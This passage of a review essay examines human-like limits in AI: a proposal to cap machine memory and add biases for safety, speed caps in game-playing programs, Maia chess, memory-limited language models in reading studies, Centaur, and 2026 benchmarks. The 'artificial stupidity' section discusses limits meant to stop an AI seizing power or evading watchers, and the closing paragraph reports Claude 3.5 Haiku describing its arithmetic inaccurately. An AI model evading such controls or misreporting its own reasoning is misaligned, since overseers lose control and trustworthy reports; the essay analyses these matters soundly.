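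Other researchers have changed the format of the test. In *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans* (2024), Rathi, Taylor and colleagues gave people and language models transcripts of earlier tests to judge. These readers did worse than interrogators who could ask their own questions. *The Collective Turing Test* (2025) used group discussions like those on social media. People identified the real discussion less often when the fake one came from Llama 3 70B than from GPT-4o, and length had no significant effect. *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026) reuses 557 pairs of conversations from Jones and Bergen's three-party test to measure how well language models can spot the machine.

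### A proposal to build in human limits

Michaël Trazzi and Roman Yampolskiy want engineers to deliberately limit machines for safety, which is roughly what they mean by "artificial stupidity." They argue that there is no reason to expect a general AI to share human limits unless designers impose them, and that an AI without those limits could become a superintelligence that people can't control. They propose measuring what people can do and holding the machine to that level or below.

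| Human limit | Figure they use | Restriction they propose |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term memory | 10^10 to 10^15 bits | About 10^7 bits, and never more than 10 gigabytes |
| Working memory | Seven items, plus or minus two | Two or three pointers to items in long-term memory |
| Recognising a complex image | Up to 100 milliseconds | A delay that depends on the image |
| Making a choice | Time rises with the uncertainty | Decisions that slow down by the same rule |
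| Computation | At most 10^17 operations per second | A cap, combined with limits on the software |

The rule for choices is Hick's law, which psychologists write as

T = a + b × H

Here T is the time a decision takes, H is the uncertainty in bits, and a and b are constants measured for the task. With n equally likely options, H is log₂ n. Each doubling of the options raises H by 1 and so adds the same amount of time. Going from two options to eight, for example, raises H from 1 to 3.

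Trazzi and Yampolskiy also list 14 human biases that might make a machine safer. The planning fallacy, a tendency to underestimate how long things take, is supposed to spoil any plan to seize power. Status quo bias would make the machine prefer to leave things as they are, and the spotlight effect would make it overestimate how many people are watching it. They warn designers to add biases cautiously, since some lead to irrational behaviour.

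Some of these biases could just as easily do harm. The hope is that confirmation bias will strengthen a machine's belief that helping people is good, but it would equally strengthen a belief that people are obstacles. A machine that underestimates how much time a takeover needs might also try one too early.

A more basic problem with the memory limit is that a cap on total storage can't separate the memory a mind needs to work at all from the memory that lets it recite an encyclopedia. Trazzi and Yampolskiy's 2018 proposal covers only machines that use neural networks to emulate the parts of a brain. Even the simple human brain model estimated earlier from the memory a mouse model needs per neuron would take more than a petabyte, a billion times their suggested 10^7 bits. LLaMa 3.1 has 405 billion adjustable numbers and takes up about 810 gigabytes at 16 bits each, 81 times their upper limit.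 They chose that upper limit because a machine with more storage could hold all of English Wikipedia. They acknowledge that it may be impossible to build a general intelligence under such tight limits.

Trazzi and Yampolskiy (2020), in *Artificial Stupidity*, say that standard data on human limits don't exist for many tasks, and that nobody has collected the known figures in one place. They themselves use the psychologist George Miller's 1956 figure of about seven items for working memory, though many psychologists now put it at four or five. People also differ from each other, and the same person does worse when tired. An engineer who wants to limit a machine to human level must therefore choose which person to match, and whether to match that person rested or tired.

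To limit a machine deliberately to human ability, designers must know every relevant human limit in advance. If they miss one, the machine will be superhuman in that ability. Someone making an accurate emulation wouldn't need that knowledge, because copying the brain's circuits would also copy their limits.

### How fair were the limits on game players?

StarCraft II is a strategy game in which players build armies and fight in real time. A program that gives thousands of orders a minute can win battles with fairly poor strategy. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, wanted its program AlphaStar to win by making good decisions, so it restricted the program's speed. In the matches DeepMind announced in January 2019, AlphaStar took an average of 350 milliseconds to respond to what it observed. It could take no more than 50 actions in any five seconds and 300 in any minute. It beat two professionals,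 Dario Wünsch and Grzegorz Komincz, each by five games to none.

AlphaStar averaged about 280 actions a minute, fewer than either opponent. Aleksi Pietikäinen argued in a blog post that month that the comparison was misleading. Professionals often click several times to give one order, which inflates their totals, whereas nearly all of AlphaStar's actions had an effect. AlphaStar also acted much faster during battles, and more precisely than any human hand could. The cap allowed these bursts because it limited the rate to 600 actions a minute over five seconds, or 50 actions in total. The program could use all 50 in one second, a rate of 3,000 a minute.

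These versions could also see every visible part of the map at once, while a person has to move the camera from place to place. DeepMind trained another version that had to use the camera, and Komincz beat it in a live game. That version had trained for only seven days, so its defeat doesn't show how much the camera mattered.

Oriol Vinyals and colleagues described a more restricted AlphaStar in *Nature* in October 2019. It had to use the camera and could take at most 22 actions in any five seconds, with each camera movement counting as one. One action could still combine choosing a unit, giving it an order and picking a target, which the game counts as up to three actions. Wünsch, who had joined the project, said it felt fair to play against. AlphaStar still ranked above 99.8 percent of the game's ranked players.

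Vinyals and colleagues also trained versions of AlphaStar under different caps on how fast it could act. Stricter caps made it much weaker, but looser ones made it weaker too. The researchers suggested that a program that can act faster may spend more of its training on the details of fighting and less on learning varied strategies.

OpenAI faced similar complaints about OpenAI Five, which played the team game Dota 2. Before a public match in August 2018, the company raised the program's reaction time from 80 to 200 milliseconds, close to a person's. It reported no visible change in play and credited the program's strength to teamwork. But the program received the positions and health of all visible characters as numbers, so it didn't have to find them on a screen. The technology site Motherboard called this "basically cheating". In April 2019, OpenAI Five beat the world champions, OG, in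 a version of the game limited to 17 of its more than 100 playable characters.

Delays and caps can't make such a contest fair in every respect, because they don't offset a program's extra practice. OpenAI Five had played the equivalent of about 45,000 years of Dota. Whether that is unfair depends on what the match is meant to measure. The practice matters less than the program's reflexes if the aim is to test whether it can plan as well as a person during a game, but it matters most if the aim is to compare how well people and programs learn.

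These systems fit the argument from hardware, because their designers had to slow them down to get a reasonable comparison with people. A silicon neuron placed among living cells needs its delay to work, but AlphaStar would have run without one. However, much of AlphaStar's advantage came from its direct connection to the game, whereas a person's orders have to pass through muscles and a mouse. A human player with a direct link from her brain to the game might also give orders faster than she can click.

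### Why a weaker chess program isn't more human

Chess websites have weakened their programs for years so that ordinary people can enjoy playing them. They usually limit how many moves ahead the program looks. This lowers its rating, a number that rises when a player wins and falls when she loses. But two players with the same rating can make very different mistakes. For example, if each finds a good move in 80 out of 100 positions, they might go wrong in the same 20 positions or in 20 different ones.

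McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, measured how often chess programs choose the move a person played. They took games from the website Lichess and grouped them by the players' ratings, from 1100 to 1900 (the average is about 1500). Each group had roughly 500,000 positions. They left out the opening moves, which many players memorise, and rushed moves at the end.

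The researchers tested three kinds of chess program. Stockfish, the computer world champion at the time, searches through sequences of moves, and they limited it to depths of 1 to 15, where a depth of 1 is a single move by one player. Leela learned by playing against itself, and they used versions from different stages of its training. Their own program, Maia, has a neural network like Leela's, but it learned from 12 million human games at each rating level to predict the next move a person would make.

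| Program | Best match with human moves | Rating of the players it matched best |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, depth 1 | 39.1% | 1900 |
| Stockfish, depth 5 | 35.4% | 1900 |
| Stockfish, depth 15 | 41.1% | 1900 |
| Leela, weakest version | 26.3% | 1100 |
| Leela, strongest version | 46.0% | 1900 |
| Maia, trained on players rated 1100 | 50.8% | 1200 |
| Maia, trained on players rated 1900 | 52.9% | 1900 |

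Limiting Stockfish's search depth made it worse at chess without making its mistakes more like a beginner's. At depth 15, Stockfish plays far better than someone rated 1100, yet it predicted the moves of players at that rating better than most of the shallower versions did. All the versions matched strong players better than weak ones. One likely reason the mistakes differ is that a program with limited depth checks everything up to its limit and nothing beyond it, while a person may overlook a threat on the next move and still see a long forced sequence.

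Each version of Maia, by contrast, was best at predicting the moves of players close to the level it had learned from. It also predicted almost all kinds of move, including blunders, better than every version of Leela.

A score of 53 percent is better than it sounds, because people at the same level often choose different moves. If 70 percent of players in a position make the same good move and 30 percent make the same blunder, a program that predicts only one move can't be right more than 70 percent of the time in that position.

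The example also shows how an imitator can become better than the people it imitates. Maia names the most popular move, so in this position it would never blunder, although 30 percent of its models do. This probably helps to explain why the version trained on players rated 1100 has earned a Lichess rating several hundred points higher. To blunder as often as they do, it would have to choose at random, making the sound move 70 percent of the time. But then it would match a given player's move only

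0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58 percent

of the time, instead of 70. The version that plays more like a person is worse at predicting one. Designers who want human-level play from such a program must put the variation back, much as programmers have to add noise to a model of a neuron.

Maia's nine separate models can give inconsistent results. For example, the one for players rated 1500 might find a move that those for 1300 and 1700 both miss. *Maia-2* (2024) replaces them with a single model that takes the players' ratings as an input, so its predictions change more smoothly with skill. *A Behavior-Based Knowledge Representation Improves Prediction of Players' Moves in Chess* (2025) claims a 25 percent improvement over Maia, and points out that Maia doesn't explicitly model the thinking that leads to a move.

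Allie, a chess program that Yiming Zhang and colleagues described in 2024, also predicts how long a person would think and when they would resign. It searches ahead longer in positions where people would think longer. In online games against players rated from 1000 to 2600, its strength differed from its opponents' by only 49 rating points on average.

### The same move for different reasons

A weakened Stockfish can match a person's results, and Maia can also match many of her mistakes, but neither reproduces the thinking behind her moves. People look ahead at least some of the time when they play chess. When McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg let Maia look ahead too, its accuracy at predicting human moves fell by 5 to 10 percentage points, so their best model of human moves doesn't look ahead.

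In Zanichelli and colleagues' terms, Maia is a simulation of a player, not an emulation. If the rules changed so that pawns could move backwards, human players would understand the new rule at once but play badly at first. An accurate emulation of a player would do the same. Maia would keep predicting moves for ordinary chess until someone trained it on games played under the new rule.

None of these systems was a copy of a brain. DeepMind capped AlphaStar's actions because it had no hands to slow it down, and Turing's machine had to make deliberate mistakes because its circuits were made for adding. These were good reasons to limit them, but they don't apply to an emulated player.

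Maia also shows that a machine can acquire human limits without designers capping its abilities or copying a brain. The version trained on weak players' games learned to miss the tactics those players had missed, without being programmed to miss them. The same method could work for other skills with enough recorded human decisions, although few are as well documented as chess. Where there are too few records, designers would have to measure human limits and add them by hand, as researchers have done with the memory of some language models.

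## Language models in psychology experiments

Psychologists use language models as stand-ins for people in studies of reading and decision-making. A model with far more memory than a person makes a poor stand-in, so some researchers have tried removing part of its memory to see whether it then behaves more like a person.

### Surprise and reading speed

A language model works through a text one word at a time and gives every possible next word a probability. Researchers convert the probability of the word that actually comes next into a number called surprisal:

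surprisal = −log₂ P(word, given the words before it)

A word with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 1 bit, and a word with a probability of one in a thousand has about 10 bits. People read predictable words faster. In *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, Oh and Linzen (2025) give the example of a sentence that begins "I purchased a". Most readers would find "banana" easier to predict than "cassowary", so a good model of a reader should give "cassowary" the higher surprisal.

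Researchers test a model against the time people spend reading each word. In some experiments people press a key to reveal the next word, and in others a camera tracks their eyes. Researchers predict these times from simple facts such as word length, then add the model's surprisal and measure how much the prediction improves. The usual measure is log-likelihood, which rises as the prediction assigns a higher probability to the observed times.

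In early studies, language models that were better at predicting text were also better at predicting reading times. Around 2022 researchers began to find the opposite. Oh and Schuler (2022), in *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, compared 17 models from three families. The largest model had over 500 times as many parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) as the smallest. The reading times came from the key presses of 181 people reading stories and the eye movements of ten people reading newspaper editorials. In every family the smallest model predicted reading times best, and larger ones did steadily worse. All 17 models are much weaker than the leading models of 2026.

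The larger models went wrong mostly on nouns and adjectives, and especially on names. For these words, the largest model's surprisal was typically more than 2 bits below the smallest model's, so it gave them more than four times the probability. It therefore predicted that people would read them faster than they did. Oh and Schuler explain this by saying that large models memorise more of their training text, including rare words that most readers couldn't predict. For names, this is probably only part of the explanation, because people also slow down when a name brings associations to mind. For example, a reader may linger on "Presley" after "Elvis" even though a model can easily predict it.

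The amount of training text matters, as well as the size of the model. In *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best*, Oh and Schuler (2023) found that most models of modern size fit reading times best after training on about two billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and that more training made the fit worse. According to Oh and Linzen, a typical English-speaking child has encountered at most 100 million words by the age of 12, whereas the Llama 3 models were trained on up to 15 trillion, or 150,000 times as many.

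Oh and Linzen call the predictions of large language models superhuman, and give the example of a sentence about the city where Elvis Presley was born. A large model will give a high probability to Tupelo. A reader who doesn't know the answer will find many cities somewhat likely and will slow down at the right one, but a Presley fan won't. Oh and Linzen also describe a study in which extra training on biology and physics textbooks helped a model predict the reading times of people who knew those subjects, though the training stopped helping beyond a certain amount. A researcher who wants to remove a model's excess knowledge therefore has to decide which readers the model should match.

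### Reading the same passage again

Large models also have an advantage in short-term memory. Most are transformers, which can look back at any earlier word in their context window (the stretch of text they can take in at once), and words from far back are as clear as recent ones. People forget the exact words of a sentence soon after reading it.

In *Humans and language models diverge when predicting repeating text*, Vaidya, Turek and Huth (2023) compared the two kinds of memory by showing people the same passage several times in a row. They recruited 100 people online and used five passages from spoken stories. The words appeared one at a time, for 400 milliseconds each, and about every 13 words participants had to type the word they expected next. Vaidya and colleagues gave the same text to GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019.

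On a first reading, people and GPT-2 were accurate on mostly the same words. For one passage, the correlation between their accuracies was 0.87 on the first reading, 0.24 on the second and 0.05 on the third. People improved a little each time, while GPT-2 was nearly perfect from the second reading on.

Vaidya and colleagues traced much of this to parts of the network called induction heads. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and raises the probability of whatever came next there. One of the passages mentions a woman with a "really cool job washing dogs". When the model reaches "washing" for the second time, an induction head finds the first "washing" and copies "dogs".

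The researchers then weakened the model's access to distant words in one of its 12 layers. They tuned the strength of this change to match people's answers on one passage and tested it on the other four. When they changed the sixth layer, the model's correlation with people rose by about 0.2 on repeated readings and fell by about 0.03 on first readings. But the model also became worse at predicting ordinary stories. Its perplexity, which is 2 raised to the power of its average surprisal, rose by more than 40 percent, equivalent to about half a bit more surprisal per word. Changing the ninth layer was a better compromise, because perplexity rose by only about 15 percent.

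That decline suggests that GPT-2's general skill depends partly on its superhuman recall. GPT-2 is a small model with a short context window, so these figures may not hold for newer models.

### Shortening a model's memory

People mostly read new text, so a memory limit that helps on repeated passages might make no difference elsewhere. In *Context Limitations Make Neural Language Models More Human-Like*, Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues (2022) tested a very crude limit on ordinary newspaper text in English and Japanese. They deleted all but the last few words before a model predicted the next one. The table shows how much surprisal improved the prediction of eye movements, in thousandths of a unit of log-likelihood per word. The English and Japanese figures come from different readers, so they aren't comparable.

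| Model | Parameters | Whole sentence | Two-word window | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, English | 1.56 billion | 5.6 | 7.4 | 32% |
| GPT-2 Small, English | 117 million | 6.9 | 7.6 | 10% |
| Small LSTM, English | 27 million | 7.4 | 7.5 | 1% |
| Medium transformer, Japanese | 335 million | 8.1 | 10.0 | 23% |
| Small transformer, Japanese | 29 million | 10.7 | 12.8 | 20% |

In English, the limit helped the largest model most and made no significant difference to the smallest. The small LSTM, an older type of network, has to compress everything it has read into a memory of fixed size. Without any added limit, it predicted reading times as well as GPT-2 XL did with nearly all of its context deleted. The LSTM's design limits what it can keep, although nobody designed its memory to be human. This group of models therefore includes both a limit added deliberately and one built into the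 network. Oh and Linzen suggest returning to networks of this general kind because of that built-in limit.

People must remember more than the last two words, though, or they could not follow this sentence. The two-word limit probably improves the model's fit because it removes a lot of information that people use only weakly, along with some that they use well. Researchers can also improve the fit without changing the model's memory, by spreading its probabilities more evenly over the possible words.

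Thamma and Heilbron (2025), in *Human-like Fleeting Memory Improves Language Learning but Impairs Reading Time Prediction*, built a limit that looks more like human forgetting. They trained small transformers on 10 million or 100 million words, about as many as a child hears by the age of five or twelve. In half of them, the influence of earlier words faded with distance. The share of its influence that a token keeps is

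1 − x^(1 ÷ (e × α))

where x is how far back the token lies as a fraction of the context window, e is about 2.718 and α sets how fast memory fades. At the setting they used most, α = 2, a token halfway back keeps about 12 percent.

When the fading began with the most recent token, the models became slightly worse. They also often misspelled words, because many words consist of several tokens. Thamma and Heilbron therefore left the most recent five to ten tokens untouched, much as people briefly remember exactly what they have just heard. With this buffer, the models with fading memory learned language better than those with perfect memory. On a test of distinguishing grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, they scored 1.0 percentage point higher after the smaller amount of training and 2.3 points higher after the larger.

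But they predicted human reading times worse. On the stories, the fit fell by 176 units of log-likelihood for the models with less training and 98 for those with more. On the editorials, it fell by 17 and 18, respectively. For comparison, Kuribayashi and colleagues' gain for GPT-2 XL totaled about 380 units on the same editorials, although the two teams set up their predictions differently.

Excessive knowledge can't explain this result, because the models were trained on no more words than a child encounters. Nor did they underestimate how long people take to read rare words, as memorisation would cause them to. The timing of the limit may matter. Kuribayashi and colleagues applied theirs to GPT-2 after it had been trained with full access to its context, whereas Thamma and Heilbron trained their models with fading memory from the start. In 2024 Andrea de Varda and Marco Marelli also improved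 the fit by adding a mild preference for recent words to a finished model, but they tuned the preference on the reading times themselves. In 2025 Christian Clark and colleagues found that using the same preference during training gave no measurable improvement, but that a form which varied in strength across the network did improve the fit.

Human-like memory therefore doesn't guarantee human-like behaviour. The memory limit also made the forgetful models better at grammar, which suggests that limits don't always hold a machine back. Thamma and Heilbron think this benefit would probably shrink in models trained on billions or trillions of words, which can learn from the data alone that nearby words usually matter most.

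### A model of 160 experiments

Another way to make a language model more human is to train it on human decisions, as researchers did with chess moves. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) applied this method to a large part of experimental psychology in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They wrote out the records of 160 experiments as plain text. The experiments covered topics such as gambling, memory and learning by trial and error, and included more than 10 million choices by 60,092 participants. The researchers then trained Meta's Llama 3.1 70B to predict each choice from the instructions and everything the participant had done so far, and named the resulting model Centaur.

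Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on data from 90 percent of the participants and tested it on the rest. Their score is the average of −ln P, where P is the probability the model gave to the choice a person made, so lower is better. Centaur scored 0.44, Llama without the extra training 0.58, and the specialised models that psychologists had built for particular experiments 0.56. This corresponds to Centaur typically giving the person's choice a probability of about 64 percent, and the specialised models about 57 percent. Centaur scored better than the specialised models in all but one experiment.

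Centaur also did well on some experiments that were not in its training data. One replaced a story about spaceships with one about magic carpets, and another offered three options where similar experiments had offered two. In the three-option experiment, Centaur scored 0.42 (lower is better), while a specialised model fitted to the two-option version scored 0.98, only a little better than guessing.

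A model can predict a person's next choice more easily when it sees all their earlier ones. Binz and colleagues therefore also had Centaur take part in three experiments by itself, building on its own choices. In a gambling task, it earned an average of 54.1 points, compared with 52.8 for people, and explored unfamiliar options about as much as they did. It performed close to human level in these tests, though nobody had restricted it.

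### Remembering a list of digits

Jeffrey Bowers, a cognitive scientist at the University of Bristol, and his colleagues tested Centaur on tasks further from its training data. In *Centaur: A model without a theory*, they argue that it lacks the most basic limits of human cognition and that simple changes to an experiment can make it behave in wildly implausible ways. O'Grady (2025) reported two of their results in the *Science* news story *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind*. Centaur could recall up to 256 digits, whereas people commonly recall about seven, and Bowers said it could be prompted to respond in 1 millisecond.

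The 1-millisecond reaction time was presumably a number that Centaur wrote in its answer. It almost certainly doesn't reflect fast hardware, because Centaur's 70 billion parameters take up 35 gigabytes at four bits each, and the type of chip that trained it needs about 17 milliseconds just to read them once. No human could react in 1 millisecond, because signals from the eye take longer than that to reach the brain.

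The digit result is more informative. Binz and colleagues left Llama's original parameters unchanged and added new ones amounting to 0.15 percent of the total. Training these could teach the model which choices people tend to make, but Llama could still look back and copy. According to University of Edinburgh lecture slides summarising the criticism, Centaur had captured people's answers well on digit lists of the length used in its evaluation. It had learned to produce human results in that range without acquiring the memory limit that causes them in people.

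An engineer could add a limit directly. Suppose a model can see only the last seven digits in its text, including any it writes itself. Given a list of seven, it copies the first digit, which pushes the original out of view and leaves the second as the next to copy. It repeats the whole list correctly this way. With a list of eight, the first digit is already out of view when the model starts to answer, so it has to guess. Each guess pushes out the digit it has to write next, so it ends up guessing all eight, and the chance of getting them all right is one in 100 million.

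| Who repeats the list | 7 digits | 8 digits | 256 digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical person | Often correct | Often a mistake or two, such as swapped neighbours | A few digits |
| Model without a memory limit | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| Model that sees only the last seven digits | Correct | Guesses every digit | Guesses every digit |
| Accurate emulation of the person | As the person | As the person | As the person |

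The restricted model has a human digit span, but its mistakes are unlike a person's. A memory that fades with distance would cut off less abruptly. But when a model repeats a list from the beginning, the next digit is always the same distance back, which is the length of the list. If fading depends only on distance, the model is equally likely to fail at every position, whereas people usually remember the beginning and end of a list better than the middle. The engineer would need to add another rule to copy that pattern.

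These studies are good evidence that a machine that works differently from a brain may need added limits to perform like a person, even after training on human behaviour. They give no reason to think that an accurate copy of a brain would need such limits. None of the studies tested an emulation, which would inherit its forgetting from the copied circuits, and none of their models has parts that correspond to a person's neurons.

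### Other objections, and what Centaur is good for

Several other critics think Centaur predicts behaviour without reproducing the thinking behind it. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) makes this criticism and argues that the same approach could fit almost any data with regular patterns, whether or not the data came from people. Binz and colleagues had found that Centaur predicted people's choices in economic games with 64 percent accuracy, but an artificial player's choices with only 35 percent. This shows that Centaur is tuned to people, but not that the method would fail on other data.

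Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, concluded that Centaur was not yet reliable enough to replace human participants. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) proposes weighing how closely a model's output resembles people's against how well the model respects the constraints in psychological theories. *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* raises the possibility that Centaur predicts choices without using the task. For example, it could predict that a participant who has pressed the same key five times will probably press it again. Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking* says that Centaur's developers had not answered the site's questions about such criticism by publication.

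Their original paper partly answers the charge that Centaur explains nothing. Centaur didn't explain people's choices in one experiment, but it helped Binz and colleagues find a rule that might. People in the experiment chose between two products, each rated by four experts. Another language model, DeepSeek-R1, produced a simple rule: choose the product with more good ratings, and in a tie, trust the best expert. Centaur correctly predicted some choices that the rule got wrong, and in all of them people had sided with a better expert against the majority. The team changed the rule to a weighted mixture of the two considerations, and it then fit people's choices as well as Centaur did.

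Bowers's digit test is harder to answer, because the paper claims that Centaur can simulate behaviour in any experiment that can be put into words, and repeating a list of digits is one. A stricter version of the test would include practice. In 1980 Anders Ericsson, William Chase and Steve Faloon described a student who began with an ordinary span of seven digits and reached 79 after about 230 hours of training. He did this largely by treating groups of digits as running times, and his span for letters stayed at about six. An accurate emulation of him would improve in the same way with the same training. Centaur could repeat 256 digits without any practice. Letting a model see only seven digits would not reproduce the student's improvement either, because the model would still fail at eight after years of practice.

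## Where current AI systems exceed people, and why

The best AI systems of 2026 can solve research-level mathematics problems, but the best ones of 2023 often failed to multiply two three-digit numbers, even though their chips could already do so. This suggests that a mind does not automatically take on the strengths of its chips. How much the advantages of current systems add to the argument from hardware therefore depends on their causes as well as their size.

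### Scoring ten abilities separately

An overall score can hide large gaps between a system's abilities. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) proposes scoring each ability separately against that of a well-educated adult. It uses ten broad abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification psychologists developed from a century of intelligence testing, and scores each out of 10.

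| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing new long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

These scores are a year old, and newer models would probably do better on several rows. The scores also show weaknesses better than strengths, because a model that beat every mathematician alive would get the same 10 points for mathematics as one that matches an educated adult.

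GPT-5's speed score is a problem for the argument from hardware. The model ran on chips that tick billions of times a second, but it earned points on only three of the ten speed tests: reading, writing and simple sums. It got nothing on tests such as reacting to a signal or moving a mouse pointer. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that it was slow at handling images and sound, and often took a long time to answer when it reasoned first. A large model needs so much computation for each response that it can be slow even on very fast hardware, as a detailed brain model can.

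GPT-5 scored zero for storing memories, even though the chips it runs on store data perfectly. It could use anything in its current conversation, but it couldn't learn an address on Monday and recall it on Tuesday. Developers get around this by giving models very long conversations to look back on, or a database to search. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and expect them to fail on tasks that require weeks of accumulated experience.

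### Hard mathematics

FrontierMath is a collection of difficult mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI. The hardest group, Tier 4, has 43 problems. Epoch has published two of them and tests models on the other 41. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a correction in June 2026 fixed errors in 42 percent of the whole collection.

OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a score of 98 percent on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, which fits 40 correct answers out of 41. Earlier that year, GPT-5.4 Pro had scored 38 percent on the uncorrected version of the test, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. LLM Reference, a website that collects test results, lists a perfect score for GPT-6.1 Sol in a run that Epoch started on 29 September.

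OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and can see some of the problems, which could inflate its models' scores. But GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25 percent of the Tier 4 problems that OpenAI could see and 55 percent of those it couldn't, so access doesn't seem to have helped that model. Models can also run Python programs while they work, according to Our World in Data's guide to the easier tiers, so the scores don't measure unaided thought.

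A model with a high score can solve nearly all of these problems, even though they come from many fields and a specialist may need days to solve one. Few mathematicians, if any, could do the same. But a high score doesn't mean the model is ahead of every person on every problem, because whoever wrote each problem knew the answer.

Problems that nobody has solved are a better test of whether a model can go beyond the best people. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom chose 68 open questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and gave five AI systems a budget of $300 per question. A system had to prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Astra solved only two of the 68 (3 percent), but no person had solved either.

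### Learning a game without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions, so players have to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning. ARC Prize, which runs the test, says people can solve every game. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores from earlier in 2026 of 0.43 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18 percent for Anthropic's Opus 4.7. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored much higher in September, but its results depended heavily on the harness, the program that passes the game to the model and sends back its moves. The table comes from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

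| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

In the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses the record when it gets too long. That is arguably closer to how a person plays, because people remember their reasoning from one move to the next. ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare companies' models, and thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with it.

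Other results also suggest that much of the earlier failure came from forgetting. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the effect of similar changes on GPT-5.6 Sol. Strands Agents, which makes harness software, claims to have raised the score of Anthropic's Opus 5 from 30.16 to 99.95 percent, although nobody seems to have checked this independently. Many news stories compared Astra's 99.9 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent, but The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that those figures come from different harnesses. On the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8 to 62.7 percent, still a very large gain for one generation of models.

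With the Provider Adapter, Astra also learned the games from less experience than people did. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and recorded how many actions they took. Astra used fewer actions than the median successful player on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to stay ahead on this measure.

Fast chips don't directly explain that result, because the games wait for the player and count actions instead of seconds. But speed might help indirectly. The human players attempted about nine games in a 90-minute session, so some may have pressed keys before thinking. An emulated person on a fast computer would have had longer to plan each move.

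ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is an AGI, since the games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike most of life. Astra still falls well short of people when it has only its own notes to rely on. Hendrycks and colleagues left physical skills out of their test, and robots are still much less reliable than people at housework.

### Multiplying without a calculator

Language models run on chips designed mainly for multiplying numbers, so arithmetic directly tests whether a mind gains the abilities of the chip it runs on. When Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) asked models to multiply pairs of three-digit numbers in *Faith and Fate*, ChatGPT got 55 percent right and GPT-4 got 59 percent. The team then trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplications. It became almost perfect at problems of the sizes in its training data, but did very badly on larger ones, such as four digits by four.

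GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, and its chips do roughly one multiplication per parameter for every token it writes. The chips do this arithmetic almost flawlessly, but GPT-3 can still give the wrong answer when asked to multiply two four-digit numbers, a task that takes only 16 one-digit multiplications.

The models often got the digits at either end right. In 347 × 586 = 203,342, the last digit depends only on 7 × 6 = 42, and a rough estimate such as 350 × 600 = 210,000 gives the first. The digits in the middle depend on nearly everything. Dziri and colleagues also argued that small mistakes multiply over a long calculation. If a sum takes 20 steps and a model gets each one right 97 percent of the time, it reaches the correct answer in

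0.97^20 = 54 percent

of cases.

Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, studied the middle digits in small transformers. In long multiplication, each column has a total:

column total = products of digits in that column + carry from the column to its right

The last digit of each column's total goes into the answer, and the rest carries over to the next column. When two four-digit numbers are multiplied, the fourth column from the right contains four products, and the carry into it depends on six more. To write the digit for that column, a model has to combine ten products of digits scattered along the line of text.

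Bai and colleagues trained a small transformer on four-digit multiplication using only questions and answers, and it got less than 1 percent right. A larger one did no better. Both learned the digits at the ends of the answer but got stuck on the four middle digits. The researchers then trained the small model on examples that showed the working, and removed a little more of the working at each stage until only the question and answer remained. This model got every answer right. They found that its first layer picked out pairs of digits and stored information about their products, and its second layer retrieved the ones it needed for each column.

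*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) attributes the difficulty to writing the problem as a single line. On a two-dimensional grid, like the columns a child uses on paper, each step involves only neighbouring cells, and a model with 321 parameters is enough. On either account, the difficulty depends on what the model learned and how the problem was presented, not on how well the chip multiplies.

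Even when a model gets a sum right, it may not be doing arithmetic the way its chip does. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One set of internal signals estimates the sum at about 92, while another computes the last digit, which must be 5 because 6 plus 9 is 15. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the correct answer. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. It had learned that explanation from people, although it had learned to add differently.

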